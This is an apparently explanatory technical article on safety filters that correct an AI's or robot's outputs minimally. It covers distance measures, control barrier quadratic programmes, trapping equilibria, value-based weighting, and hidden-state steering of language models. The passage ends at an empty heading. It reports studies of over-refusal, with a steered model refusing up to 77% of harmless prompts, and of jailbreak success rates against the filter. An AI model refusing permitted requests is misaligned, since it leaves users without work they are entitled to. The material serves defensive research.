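# Choosing the distance measure for minimally invasive corrections to an AI's outputs

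## What it means to correct an AI's output as little as possible

A safety filter checks what an AI system proposes to do and replaces the proposal if it would break a rule. Control engineers build such filters for cars, drones and robots, and more recently researchers have applied them to language models. Filters are usually designed to interfere as little as possible, so the replacement should stay close to what the AI proposed. Closeness can be measured in several ways, and two filters that enforce the same rule can make different corrections because they use different measures.

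Suppose a delivery drone is flying at 4 metres per second towards a pillar. Its controller proposes to carry on, and only two other commands would avoid a crash. The drone could slow to 3 metres per second, which leaves it room to stop, or it could keep its forward speed and add 1.5 metres per second sideways. Slowing changes the command by 1 metre per second and swerving changes it by 1.5, so a filter that minimises the change in the command would slow the drone down. But the drone would then have to stop in front of the pillar and go round it from a standstill, which would delay it by perhaps ten seconds. Swerving would delay it by only one, so a filter that minimises delay would make the drone swerve.

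Text has the same ambiguity. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes a hypothetical dialogue in which a filter amends an assistant's advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Other cases leave more choice. Suppose a recipe assistant is about to write "Scatter peanuts over the noodles" to a user with a peanut allergy, and a rule forbids the word "peanuts". "Walnuts" is the closest of the obvious substitutes in spelling, with three letters changed. The language model might most often write "cashews" if it can't write "peanuts". A cook might think sesame would be best for the dish.

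### The general problem

A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, either one output or a probability for each possible output. The nominal policy is the AI or controller whose proposed outputs the filter checks. The allowed set contains the outputs that satisfy the constraint in the current situation. The filter passes an allowed output unchanged and replaces a forbidden one. With p for what the nominal policy proposes and A for the allowed set, the filter solves this problem:

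minimise D(q, p) over all q in A.

D is the distance measure, and the q that minimises it is the projection of p. D need not be a distance in the strict mathematical sense; some useful measures change value when p and q are swapped. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, similarly describe any safety filter as a set of safe inputs and an operator that maps the nominal input into that set.

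The problem can have more than one solution, or none. If the pillar is directly ahead, swerving left and swerving right change the command equally, so both are minimal corrections. If no output is allowed, there is no solution. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot filter that handles this second case by moving towards the action with the least predicted harm, which is a different aim from staying close to the proposal.

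*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts filters that project, meaning they solve for the closest allowed control, with filters that switch to a fallback controller once the system reaches the edge of its safe region. Switching is the least restrictive scheme in principle, since it leaves the nominal controller alone until that edge, but it can make the controls chatter when the controller keeps driving the system back there. The fallback may also ignore the task, so the robot filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) stays close to the nominal action instead of taking the safest action it can find. For a block-stacking task, it draws 200 candidate actions, discards those whose safety score falls below a threshold, and picks the remaining one nearest to the nominal action.

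For language models, the common replacement is a refusal, but refusal belongs in the allowed set only where inaction is safe. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can cause a crash by refusing to steer a car that is moving fast toward an obstacle.

### One output or a distribution over outputs

The symbol p can stand for a single output, such as a steering command, or for a whole probability distribution, such as a language model's probabilities for the next token (a word or fragment of a word). *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) covers both cases. For a vehicle, the filter minimises the squared difference between the nominal control and the executed one, subject to a safety condition. For text, it minimises the KL divergence between the filtered distribution and the original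 one, subject to the condition that every token with nonzero probability after filtering satisfies the rule. The solution sets each forbidden token's probability to zero and scales up the rest in proportion.

In the recipe example, suppose the model gives "peanuts" a probability of 0.60, "cashews" 0.24, "sesame" 0.12 and "walnuts" 0.04. Removing "peanuts" and rescaling gives 0.60 for "cashews", 0.30 for "sesame" and 0.10 for "walnuts". "Cashews" remains twice as likely as "sesame".

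A filter that always wrote "cashews" would obey the rule just as strictly. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that a model can trivially satisfy a constraint by only ever producing one permissible sequence, so the constraint cannot be the whole specification. They also require that the model's original distribution be distorted as little as possible. Measured by KL divergence, the least distorted distribution that always satisfies the rule is the original conditioned on the rule being satisfied.

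Correcting each output separately can produce a distribution far from the model's original one. Suppose a filter lets permitted replies through and replaces every "peanuts" with the nearest word by spelling. Each correction changes as few letters as possible, but the probability of "walnuts" rises from 0.04 to 0.64, so a word the model rarely chose becomes its usual answer. If the filter instead discarded each forbidden reply and sampled again until one passed, it would reproduce the conditioned distribution exactly, though this takes a lot of computation when the model seldom satisfies the rule.

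### Four measures

Action distance measures how much the executed action differs from the proposed one, usually as the sum of the squared differences in each component of the command. Computing it requires no knowledge of the task.

Value loss compares actions by their consequences for the task. The action value, Q(x,u), is the expected total future reward after taking action u in state x, and the value loss is the drop in Q from the nominal action to the replacement. If the drone's reward is −1 for each second until delivery, the proposed action has a value of −60, because the flight would take 60 seconds if the pillar weren't there. Slowing has a value of −70 and swerving has a value of −61, so their value losses are 10 and 1.

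KL divergence compares the corrected distribution with the nominal one. It is the average log ratio of the corrected probability to the nominal probability, taken over outputs drawn from the corrected distribution. It grows when the filter makes outputs that were rare under the nominal policy common.

Edit distance, which applies to sequences such as code and prose, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. It depends on the unit being edited. In letters, "walnuts" is closer to "peanuts" than "cashews" is, but in whole words, replacing "peanuts" with any other word is one edit.

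### What the constraint guarantees and what the measure decides

The safety guarantee comes from the constraint alone. Lin and Xu (2026) prove this in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* for a system that moves in discrete steps. At each state, the allowed actions are those that lead to a safe next state. The filter always chooses an allowed action, whatever it minimises, so the next state is safe. Repeating this argument at every step shows that the system stays safe throughout, provided that it starts safe and an allowed action always exists. Because the proof doesn't depend on the objective, a designer can change the distance measure, or even learn it from data, without having to prove safety again.

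This separation holds for filters that enforce the constraint exactly. Zhang and colleagues instead train a neural network to approximate the projection, using a loss that adds the squared change in the action to a weighted penalty for violating the safety condition. With a finite weight, a large enough reduction in distance can outweigh a small violation. They raise the weight during training to prioritize safety, and they do not claim a formal guarantee for the learned filter.

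The choice of measure therefore makes no difference in two situations. When the nominal output is already allowed, projection leaves it unchanged, because every measure ranks an output as closest to itself. When only one output is allowed, every measure selects it. The first case assumes that the filter is a pure projection. A filter that takes the allowed action with the highest Q may overrule an allowed proposal because another action scores better. It leaves allowed proposals unchanged only if the nominal policy already picks the action with the highest Q, as Lin and Xu assume theirs does.

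No distance measure can fix a wrongly drawn allowed set. If the user with the peanut allergy also reacts to tree nuts, a rule that forbids only the word "peanuts" still allows "walnuts" and "cashews", which are both dangerous. Pandya and colleagues try to avoid this kind of gap by defining failure in terms of outcomes. In their shopping example, the constraint is on the user's bank balance, regardless of the words the agent used to place the order.

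Outcomes are hard to predict, however, so a filter can still go wrong through errors in the model that predicts them. *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that when a filter learns its own model of how the world evolves, the model's errors can carry over into the safety score. A common safeguard is to train several models and distrust them where they disagree, but the models can agree closely on a prediction that is systematically wrong. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) considers a related fault, in which the filter's compressed representation of the world leaves out something that matters for safety. Better sensors do not fix this, because the compression still discards the information. For text, Miyaoka and Inoue concede that a perfect classifier of desirable and undesirable writing is hard to build. Their classifier was trained on complete texts, but the filter has to apply it to fragments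 such as "It is a".

Minimal correction makes errors in defining the allowed set matter more. When actions vary continuously, the nearest allowed action to a forbidden one lies on the edge of the allowed set. If the set is slightly too wide, the corrected action falls in the strip that the designer should have excluded. A safety margin helps by shrinking the allowed set, without changing the distance measure.

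### Why people want small corrections

One reason to correct as little as possible is that someone has usually worked hard to make the nominal policy good at its task, and a filter should preserve as much of that competence as possible. This favours value loss as the distance measure. Lin and Xu object to straight-line distance because it disregards long-term performance, and Zhang and colleagues call filters that minimise only the immediate change in action myopic for the same reason. A general-purpose language model often has no agreed task reward. Kim and colleagues write instead of preserving the original model's useful distribution, which leads to KL divergence.

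A minimal correction can also be one that stays close to the user's intent. The clearest experiments on this replace the nominal policy with a person. In *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025), 66 people used a joystick to steer a simulated robot through a maze, with and without a filter that minimised a weighted distance from their command. With the filter there were no collisions, and people finished faster, reported less workload and felt that the robot followed their actions more accurately. The study compared the filter with no assistance, so it is better evidence for using such a filter than for this particular distance measure.

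In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) divided 83 people into three groups to drive in a car-racing simulator. One group drove unassisted. The other two had filters that used the same learned safety score but intervened differently. One filter took over completely at the last moment, and the other made the smallest change to steering, throttle and brake that met its safety condition. The smallest-change filter was active for more of the session (30.3% against 19.7%) but changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 against 0.305). Drivers with that filter felt significantly more in control. The last-moment filter is less invasive when measured by time active but more invasive when measured by the average size of its changes, so "as little as possible" is ambiguous even after a designer has chosen action distance.

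The two filters did not differ significantly in safety, but with 29 drivers in each group and very few failures under the smallest-change filter, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Lap times did not differ significantly either. Staying close to the drivers' input preserved their feeling of control but did not make them measurably faster, which is some evidence that intent and competence are separate goals.

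In the same study, drivers rated the last-moment filter as significantly less predictable than the unassisted group rated its own sessions. The unassisted group knew only that they might be receiving help. Oh and colleagues attribute the difference to abrupt corrections that ignore what the driver is doing. People who value predictability will probably accept frequent small corrections in exchange for fewer sudden ones, even if they do the task somewhat less well.

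Ease of review matters when a person has to read the result, as with code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives an example of a function with a bug that can be fixed by changing one line. The language model GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, and its version passed the same five tests. When three experienced developers compared pairs of working repairs, the majority found the patch with less surplus editing easier to review in 94.8% of the cases they could decide. If the task is only to pass the tests, both repairs have equal value, so a filter that minimised value loss would not distinguish between them.

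## Distance between actions and the control barrier quadratic programme

Most robot filters minimise action distance, and for many machines the correction then has a formula short enough to work out by hand. The formula relies on first turning a rule about the future, such as "never hit the wall", into a limit on the present command.

### The barrier condition

Let x be the state of a system, such as a robot's position, and u the command. The system is control-affine if its state changes at the rate

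ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here f(x) is the drift, the motion without any command, and the matrix g(x) converts the command into additional motion. The motion depends linearly on the command, even if it depends on the state in a complicated way.

A control barrier function (CBF), h(x), is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. By the chain rule, it changes at the rate

dh/dt = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u,

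where the gradient ∇h(x) points in the direction in which h rises fastest. The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge h may fall quickly, near the edge only slowly, and on the edge not at all. For the common choice α(h) = γh, with γ a positive constant, Ong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix Control Barrier Functions*, give the bound h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt). A system that starts with h above zero therefore never leaves the safe region.

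Take a robot that accepts a forward speed u1 and a sideways speed u2, both in metres per second. A wall runs diagonally across its path, and h is the clear distance straight ahead in metres. Driving forward at 1 metre per second shortens that distance by 1 metre per second. Because of the wall's slant, moving sideways at the same speed lengthens it by as much, so dh/dt = −u1 + u2. If the robot has 1 metre of clear distance left and γ is 1 per second, the barrier condition becomes −u1 + u2 ≥ −1, or

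u1 − u2 ≤ 1.

The nominal controller proposes (2, 0), which is full speed ahead. That would reduce the clear distance at 2 metres per second, twice the permitted rate, so the filter has to intervene.

The constant γ determines when the filter starts to act. With γ = 2, the limit at this distance would be 2 and the proposal would pass. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, describe larger values as less restrictive but more myopic, because they let the system approach the edge faster and leave more of the correction for later.

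Often the command is an acceleration. It then affects dh/dt only after a delay, and the condition above contains no u to limit. Choi and colleagues describe the usual solution, which applies the same idea twice. Define φ = dh/dt + γ1h and require dφ/dt ≥ −γ2φ. Written out, this is

d²h/dt² + (γ1 + γ2)dh/dt + γ1γ2h ≥ 0,

which is linear in the acceleration. If h and φ both start non-negative, both stay non-negative.

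### The nearest safe command

In each of these cases the barrier condition has the form a·u ≤ b, where the current state determines a and b. For the first-order condition, a = −g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) and b = ∇h(x)·f(x) + α(h). The filter then solves

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to a·u ≤ b.

This is a quadratic programme (QP), because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear. A designer who cares more about some components of the command than others can replace the objective with (u − u_nom)ᵀW(u − u_nom), where W is a positive definite weight matrix. If W is diagonal, each diagonal entry multiplies the squared change in one component. Setting W to the identity matrix gives the unweighted objective.

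To solve it, write d for the correction u − u_nom and v for the violation a·u_nom − b. If v is zero or negative, the proposal already satisfies the constraint and d = 0. Otherwise the best correction lands exactly on the limit, because a filter could shorten any correction that went further. Hence a·d = −v. At the best point on the limit, the gradient of the cost, 2Wd, must be parallel to a, since otherwise a small slide along the limit would reduce the cost. So d = −λW⁻¹a for some number λ. Substituting this into a·d = −v gives λ = v/(aᵀW⁻¹a), and therefore

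d = −v W⁻¹a / (aᵀW⁻¹a).

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for weights that may vary with the state. A filter with one constraint needs no iterative solver.

In the two-speed example, a = (1, −1), b = 1 and v = 1. With equal weights, W⁻¹a is (1, −1) and the denominator is 2, so the correction is (−0.5, +0.5) and the robot executes (1.5, 0.5). Other measures give other commands:

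| What the filter minimises | Change in (forward, sideways) speed | Executed command |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, equal weights | (−0.5, +0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Squared changes, weights 1 and 4 | (−0.8, +0.2) | (1.2, 0.2) |
| Squared changes, weights 4 and 1 | (−0.2, +0.8) | (1.8, 0.8) |
| Absolute changes, equal weights | a tie between (−1, 0), (0, +1) and every mixture of them | anything from (1, 0) to (2, 1) |
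| Absolute changes, weights 1 and 4 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Every command in the table brings u1 − u2 to exactly 1, so the barrier condition is no basis for choosing between them. But the robot might keep 90% of its forward speed or only half, depending on the command.

Squared distance spreads a correction over the components. The first small change in any component adds almost nothing to the squared distance, and each further change adds more, so using both brake and steering always gives a smaller total than relying on one. With diagonal weights, each component's share of the correction is proportional to its entry in a divided by its weight. Under absolute distance, each further unit of change in a component adds the same amount, so the smallest correction changes only the component that gains the most safety per unit of distance. If two components tie, any mixture of them is equally good.

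### Units and weights

The effect of setting W to the identity depends on the units, so the choice is not neutral. Suppose an engineer records the sideways speed in centimetres per second and leaves the forward speed in metres per second. The same objective then weights sideways changes 10,000 times as heavily as before, and the robot brakes almost to (1, 0) instead of executing (1.5, 0.5). Switching a turning rate from radians to degrees multiplies its weight by about 3,300. A car filter has to add changes in steering to changes in braking. These have no common unit, so any sum implies a judgement about how large a change in steering should count the same as a given change in braking.

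Sometimes the weighting is an extra constraint. Ong and colleagues flew five small drones that had to stay connected by radio, using a filter that minimised the sum of squared changes over the whole group. They fixed one priority drone's command at its desired value, which has the same effect as giving changes to that command infinite weight. When that drone flew out of the formation, three of the others left their positions to follow it. The fifth first moved aside to avoid a collision, then went back and relayed the signal.

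Equal weights can still work well. Zhang and colleagues used the plain squared change for a humanoid robot with 29 joints. In a simulated task of walking while avoiding a protected region, the robot was safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the reward it earned without a filter. However, they trained the walking policy with the filter in place, so the policy could adapt to the filter's corrections, which a controller finished before the filter is added can't do.

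Weighting changes by their physical effect can make the choice less arbitrary. For a system with ẋ = Ax + Bu, Mestres and colleagues use W = BᵀB in several results. The objective then equals ‖B(u − u_nom)‖², the squared change in the state's velocity. Rescaling an actuator's units no longer alters the correction, although rescaling the state's units still can. Weights can also come from the action value, so that the objective penalises changes more when they do more harm to the task. With only one input and one constraint, as in a car that can brake but not steer, the weights cancel out of the formula.

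### When a cost function keeps the filter continuous

Lin and Xu's proof that safety doesn't depend on the objective covers discrete-time systems. In continuous time the objective matters a little more, because the standard theorems also require the filtered command to vary continuously with the state. Ong and colleagues show that the usual squared distance meets this requirement if, at every safe state, some command strictly satisfies the barrier conditions.

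They also consider a general cost J(x,u) in place of squared distance, and write that continuity still holds if J is continuous in the state and strictly convex in the command. Strict convexity means that the cost halfway between two different commands is below the average of their costs. Squared distance has this property for any positive definite W, and W may vary continuously with the state.

The sum of absolute changes isn't strictly convex, so a small change in the constraint can cause a large change in the correction. In the two-speed example, suppose the wall's slope changes gradually, so that each metre of sideways movement gains s metres of clear distance instead of 1. The constraint becomes u1 − s·u2 ≤ 1. With equal weights on absolute changes, the filter brakes to (1, 0) when s is just below 1 and swerves to about (2, 1) when s is just above it. A robot passing a gently curving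 wall would therefore jump from one command to the other, and it might chatter between them if it stayed near the switching point. The squared-distance correction, (−1, s)/(1 + s²), changes smoothly with s.

Ong and colleagues mention an alternative condition, that the commands with an objective value at or below any given level form a closed and bounded set. They omit the proof, and the condition can't replace strict convexity, because the sum of absolute changes satisfies it and the selected command can still jump. It does ensure that some command minimises the objective, which strict convexity alone does not. A designer can require both properties to avoid jumps and ensure that a minimising command exists.

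### How the smallest corrections can stop a robot

A filter that makes the smallest correction at every instant can still prevent a robot from ever finishing its task. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, demonstrated this with one round obstacle and a point robot whose command is its velocity. The goal is at the origin, and the obstacle is a disc of radius 1.5 centred on (0, 3), directly above the goal on a map. In their simulations, the robot approached from above, reached the top of the disc at (0, 4.5) and stayed there permanently. Even a robot that started at (4, 4), well clear of the obstacle, never reached the goal.

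Reis and colleagues used a programme that finds the smallest command satisfying the barrier condition while also reducing a measure of distance to the goal, V = 3x1² + x2²/2, as far as possible. The same trap appears, with simpler arithmetic, when a filter corrects a nominal controller that proposes the velocity (−6x1, −x2). This controller heads for the goal but responds six times as strongly to sideways distance as to vertical distance. At the top of the disc it proposes (0, −4.5), which points straight down into the obstacle. The barrier condition forbids any downward motion there, so the smallest correction is (0, 4.5), which cancels the proposed velocity and stops the robot. The filter repeats this correction at every instant, so the total correction grows without limit.

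A slight push along the surface doesn't free the robot. To the right of the top, the surface slopes away, which helps the robot slide down, but the controller's sideways pull draws it back. With these gains, the sideways pull is stronger anywhere within about 66 degrees of the top. V is about 10 at the top and rises to about 12 at 66 degrees on either side, so the top is a local minimum of V along the surface. In Reis and colleagues' terms, the resting point is stable if the contour of V through it curves more sharply than the obstacle does.

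Mestres and colleagues worked out where such resting points, which they call undesired equilibria, can occur. For a robot whose command is its velocity, a point on the edge of the safe region is one exactly when

u_nom(x) = −c W⁻¹∇h(x) for some c > 0.

The proposal must point directly against the filter's correction. They also proved a counting rule for one bounded obstacle in the plane. If every undesired equilibrium is either stable or a saddle, meaning a point that attracts the robot along one line and repels it to either side, then the total is odd and there is one more saddle than there are stable points. The disc example has three undesired equilibria, with a stable point at the top and a saddle 66 degrees to each side of it.

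No distance measure that keeps the filter continuous can remove all of these points. Some starting positions lead round the left of the obstacle and others round the right, so some position between them must lead to neither. Mestres and colleagues conclude that at least one undesired equilibrium must exist unless the robot can circle forever. The best outcome is a single saddle, where the robot gets stuck only from a vanishingly small set of starting positions.

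### Remedies

The weights can turn the trap into a saddle, because W appears in the equilibrium condition. Suppose the filter penalises a change in vertical speed four times as heavily as an equal change in sideways speed, so W = diag(1, 4). Let the robot be a small angle θ, in radians, to the right of the top. With equal weights, its sideways velocity after filtering is about −4.5θ, which brings it back. With weights 1 and 4, it is about +9θ, which carries it away, and the saddles at the sides disappear. Any ratio above 2 has this effect. But weights that suit one obstacle can be wrong for another, since a ratio above 18 would create a similar trap at a disc of the same size centred on (3, 0), to the right of the goal.

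An engineer can instead change the nominal controller, which changes the point from which the filter measures distance. If the controller pulls six times as hard downwards as sideways, proposing (−x1, −6x2), only a saddle remains at the top of the original disc. Without a filter, this controller and the earlier one both approach the goal at rates 1 and 6, but in different directions. Mestres and colleagues prove that for any pair of rates, one controller leaves a stable trap and another leaves only a saddle, provided the system is linear and in the plane, with two independent inputs and a round obstacle. An engineer therefore can't tell from the rates alone whether a controller will get stuck once a filter is added.

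This remedy has limits too. For a U-shaped obstacle and a system with a single input, Mestres and colleagues found a trap that persists under every linear controller that would otherwise reach the goal. Changing the weights wouldn't help either, because the system has only one input. They leave open whether a nonlinear controller could avoid the trap.

Mestres and colleagues show that changing α, or describing the same safe region with a different h, does not move the undesired equilibria. Reis and colleagues therefore added a further constraint, which forces the function V to rotate around the goal whenever the robot nears the obstacle and the pull towards the goal is about to line up with the barrier's push. The controller has to store the current rotation, so the same position can produce different commands at different times. Reis and colleagues proved that no equilibria remain on the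 obstacle's edge, and in their simulations the robot reached the goal from every starting point they had tried before.

Quadratic programmes that combine the goal and the barrier can have undesired equilibria inside the safe set as well as on its edge, whereas a filter on a nominal controller can have them only on the edge. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all the equilibria of the combined programmes and proposes a modified version.

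Other failures come from the constraint itself. The function h may depend on only part of the state, and Choi and colleagues show that a filter can keep h non-negative while the rest of the state grows without limit. Mestres and colleagues prove a stronger result for linear systems with fewer inputs than state variables. Each such system has a safe region for which every controller that keeps the system inside also lets some trajectories grow without limit, so no choice of distance measure could prevent this.

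### The same programme inside a language model

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies the quadratic programme to a language model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one of its layers computes for each token. Its barrier functions are the scores of small neural networks trained to tell hidden states in safe replies from those in harmful ones. Unlike a barrier filter on token probabilities, such as Miyaoka and Inoue's, it intervenes before the model computes any probabilities.

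Let z_t be the hidden state at token t. The model's own step is z_t − z_(t−1), which plays the part of the nominal command. When a score b(z_t) is negative, meaning that the network classifies the state as unsafe, the method looks for the step u that minimises

‖u − (z_t − z_(t−1))‖² subject to ∇b(z_t)·u + αb(z_t) ≥ 0.

The new hidden state is z_(t−1) + u, so the programme minimises the squared Euclidean distance between that state and the one the model computed, with equal weight on every coordinate. For a single barrier, the closed form applies and the correction points along ∇b. Tran and colleagues merge several barriers into one smooth function so that they can still use the formula. Their method takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 for an earlier method that searches for the nearest safe state by gradient descent.

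In the robot example, the filter acts while h is still positive, and a larger α loosens the constraint by allowing a faster approach to the edge. BarrierSteer acts once b is negative, so a larger α tightens the constraint by requiring a faster return. The main BarrierSteer experiments set α to 0.01, so the step only has to raise b, to a first approximation, by a hundredth of the current violation, and the corrected state can still be on the unsafe side.

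Tran and colleagues tested four small open models. The table gives percentages without and with steering. The first column of results is an average over nine known jailbreak attacks, and the second covers an attack that adapts to the defence. The last two columns show how often the model refused harmless prompts and how many school-level mathematics problems it solved.

| Model | Nine attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused | Mathematics solved |
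|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70.0 → 53.0 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74.0 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72.0 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62.0 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The defence works well against the nine attacks, but the barriers' training data included examples of all nine. The adaptive attack, which was not in that data, still succeeded about half the time on Gemma, with large variation between runs. The direction and size of the correction seem to matter as well as the detection of unsafe states, since the defence was substantially weaker when Tran and colleagues used the same barriers only to trigger a shift in a fixed direction.

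The conference abstract of *BarrierSteer* describes the method as preserving the model's original capabilities, which is roughly true of three of the models, but Qwen2-1.5B lost about half its score in mathematics. With gentler steering (α a tenth as large), the score was still 13.0%. It fell by a similar amount under three other steering methods. Either very small movements are enough to disrupt the model's arithmetic, or something common to these tests lowers the score, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which. Stronger steering clearly did harm. With α = 1, Qwen2-1.5B refused 77% of harmless prompts, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%.

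A short move in hidden space can change the text a lot. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, and the log odds of writing "yes" rather than "no" are ten times the first coordinate. Moving 0.3 along the first coordinate can then raise the probability of "yes" from 50% to 95%, while moving 0.3 along the second leaves it unchanged. Plain Euclidean distance counts these moves as equal, much as it counts equal-sized changes in steering and braking as equal when a designer leaves out the weights. In a real model, the later layers further complicate the relation between the size of a move and its effect on the text, and one changed token alters the context for every token after it.

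Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee applies to the hidden states, and only as far as the learned barriers capture what makes a reply unsafe. The accuracy and refusal rates are indirect evidence of how much the text changes, since a reply can be completely reworded and still be correct. A filter would have to measure changes in the wording or the probabilities of replies directly to limit them.

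## Loss of task value as the measure

The weights of 1 and 4 in the two-speed example were arbitrary. A designer who can estimate how much each command is worth to the task can derive the weights from that estimate, or skip the weights and have the filter pick the allowed command that loses the least task value.

Suppose the robot carries a load that slides when it moves sideways, so that its action value near the wall is

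Q(x,u) = Q_max − ½[(u1 − 2)² + 4u2²].

Q peaks at the proposed command, (2, 0), and a sideways change from it loses four times as much value as an equal forward change. The barrier condition still requires u1 − u2 ≤ 1. The nearest allowed command, (1.5, 0.5), is 0.71 metres per second from the proposal and loses ½(0.25 + 4 × 0.25) = 0.625 of value. The command (1.2, 0.2) is further away, at 0.82 metres per second, but loses only 0.4, the least of any allowed command.

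### Choosing the best allowed action directly

In reinforcement learning, a program learns Q from experience and then takes the action with the highest Q. A common way to make this safe is to replace that action with its projection, the nearest allowed action by straight-line distance. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, point out that the result is optimal when the best action is already allowed, but generally not otherwise. They did not estimate how much value the projection loses, which they expected to vary with the problem. Their alternative is to choose the allowed action with the highest Q.

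The filter gives the best safe policy because it chooses the allowed action with the highest Q in every state. For another safe policy to earn more, it would have to choose an allowed action with a higher Q in at least one state, and no such action exists.

The proof requires that, for every allowed action u, Q(x,u) equals the expected total reward for taking u now and the best allowed actions afterwards. Q may be wrong for forbidden actions and may even be highest at one of them, so the filter still has to impose the constraint.

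A Q-function that ignores the constraint can lead to the wrong correction. Suppose the delivery drone can swerve left or right round a pillar, and would finish in 61 seconds by the left-hand route or 63 by the right if the filter made no further corrections. On the left-hand route, however, the filter will have to steer the drone round a second pillar, which adds 14 seconds. A Q-function that leaves out this delay gives left and right values of −61 and −63, so the drone goes left, although the correct values are −75 and −63. Gros and colleagues avoid this error by considering only allowed next actions in each update of Q.

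### Weights from the curvature of Q

A learned Q can have many peaks, and finding the highest allowed one may take too long for a controller that has to act many times a second. Lin and Xu therefore replace Q with a quadratic approximation around the proposed action. Writing d for the correction u − u_nom, the approximation is

Q(x,u) ≈ Q(x,u_nom) + ∇Q·d + ½dᵀ∇²Q d,

where ∇Q is the slope of Q at the proposal and ∇²Q, the Hessian, is its matrix of second derivatives there. Lin and Xu assume that the proposal maximises Q, so the slope is zero. Setting

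W = −∇²Q(x,u_nom)

makes the value loss approximately ½dᵀWd. Minimising it is the weighted projection from the control barrier quadratic programme, with weights that now depend on the state. The problem stays convex, and therefore quick to solve, as long as the allowed set is convex.

If Q is quadratic, the approximation is exact and the weighted projection finds the best allowed action. The robot's Q has this form with W = diag(1, 4), so the weighted correction, (−0.8, +0.2), also loses the least value.

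For other Q-functions, Lin and Xu bound the error under two assumptions. The first is that the Hessian changes by at most L₂ per unit of change in the action. The second concerns a region around the proposal that contains the weighted correction, the Euclidean correction and the best allowed action. Throughout this region, Q must curve downwards by at least μ² in every direction. If D is the region's radius, measured with the weights W, the weighted correction falls short of the best allowed action by at most

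L₂D³/(3μ³).

Under the quadratic approximation, the weighted correction does at least as well as the other action, because it minimises the quadratic loss. It can do worse in actual task value only because of the terms that the approximation omits, which amount to at most L₂r³/6 for an action at ordinary distance r from the proposal. Since Q curves by at least μ² in every direction, r is at most D/μ. Adding the maximum errors for the two actions gives the bound.

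The bound grows with the cube of D, so it is much more informative for small corrections than for large ones. For the robot, take μ = 1 and D = 1.12, which is just large enough to include the Euclidean correction. If the Hessian changes by at most 0.1 per metre per second, the weighted correction is within 0.05 of the best. Lin and Xu's second theorem guarantees that the weighted correction is at least as good as the Euclidean one if the bound is no larger than the weighted correction's advantage under the quadratic approximation. That advantage is 0.625 − 0.4 = 0.225, so the condition holds for L₂ up to about 0.48.

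Lin and Xu tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that followed a path past spherical obstacles. The nominal controller planned 20 steps ahead, each a tenth of a second long, and the filter adjusted the thrust of the four rotors. Lin and Xu learned Q from the nominal controller's flights. Both projections avoided collisions and took a similar time to compute, but the weighted one stayed closer to the path near the obstacles and preserved more value. The paper shows the results as curves, without averages over repeated flights, so it is hard to tell how large or reliable the improvement is. The simulated filter could also relax the barrier condition through a slack variable, so the safety proof, which assumes a strict constraint, doesn't cover it.

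### When the proposal isn't the best action

A person or a separately designed controller often proposes an action that doesn't have the highest Q. Suppose the peak of the robot's Q moves to (0.5, 0), with the same curvature, while the proposal stays at (2, 0). The proposal is now worth 1.125 less than the peak, so minimizing the loss of value is no longer the same as minimizing the change in value.

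A filter that loses the least value picks (0.5, 0) and gains 1.125. A filter that changes the value as little as possible in either direction picks an allowed command that is also 1.125 below the peak. This could be (−1, 0), which drives the robot backwards, or (0.5, 0.75), which moves it mostly sideways. Both have the same Q, so the measure gives no basis for choosing between them. It also penalizes gains in value as much as equal losses.

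A filter that maximises Q changes even allowed proposals, and would replace (0.9, 0) with (0.5, 0). The designer can make it act only on violations, but then its output jumps at the boundary of the allowed set, where (1, 0) passes unchanged and (1.01, 0) becomes (0.5, 0). A gentler rule chooses the nearest allowed command with a Q at least as high as the proposal's, and maximises Q only if there is none. For the proposal (2, 0), this rule gives the ordinary Euclidean correction, (1.5, 0.5), which has a slightly higher Q than the proposal.

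Lin and Xu's weights are also less useful here, because they reflect the curvature of Q and ignore its slope. The weighted correction would still give (1.2, 0.2), where Q is 0.325 lower than at the best allowed command, even though Q is exactly quadratic. Their bound on the loss would have been zero. This also matters for the quadrotor, because a controller that makes its own plans might not propose the peak of the learned Q.

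### Value functions that leave out the constraints

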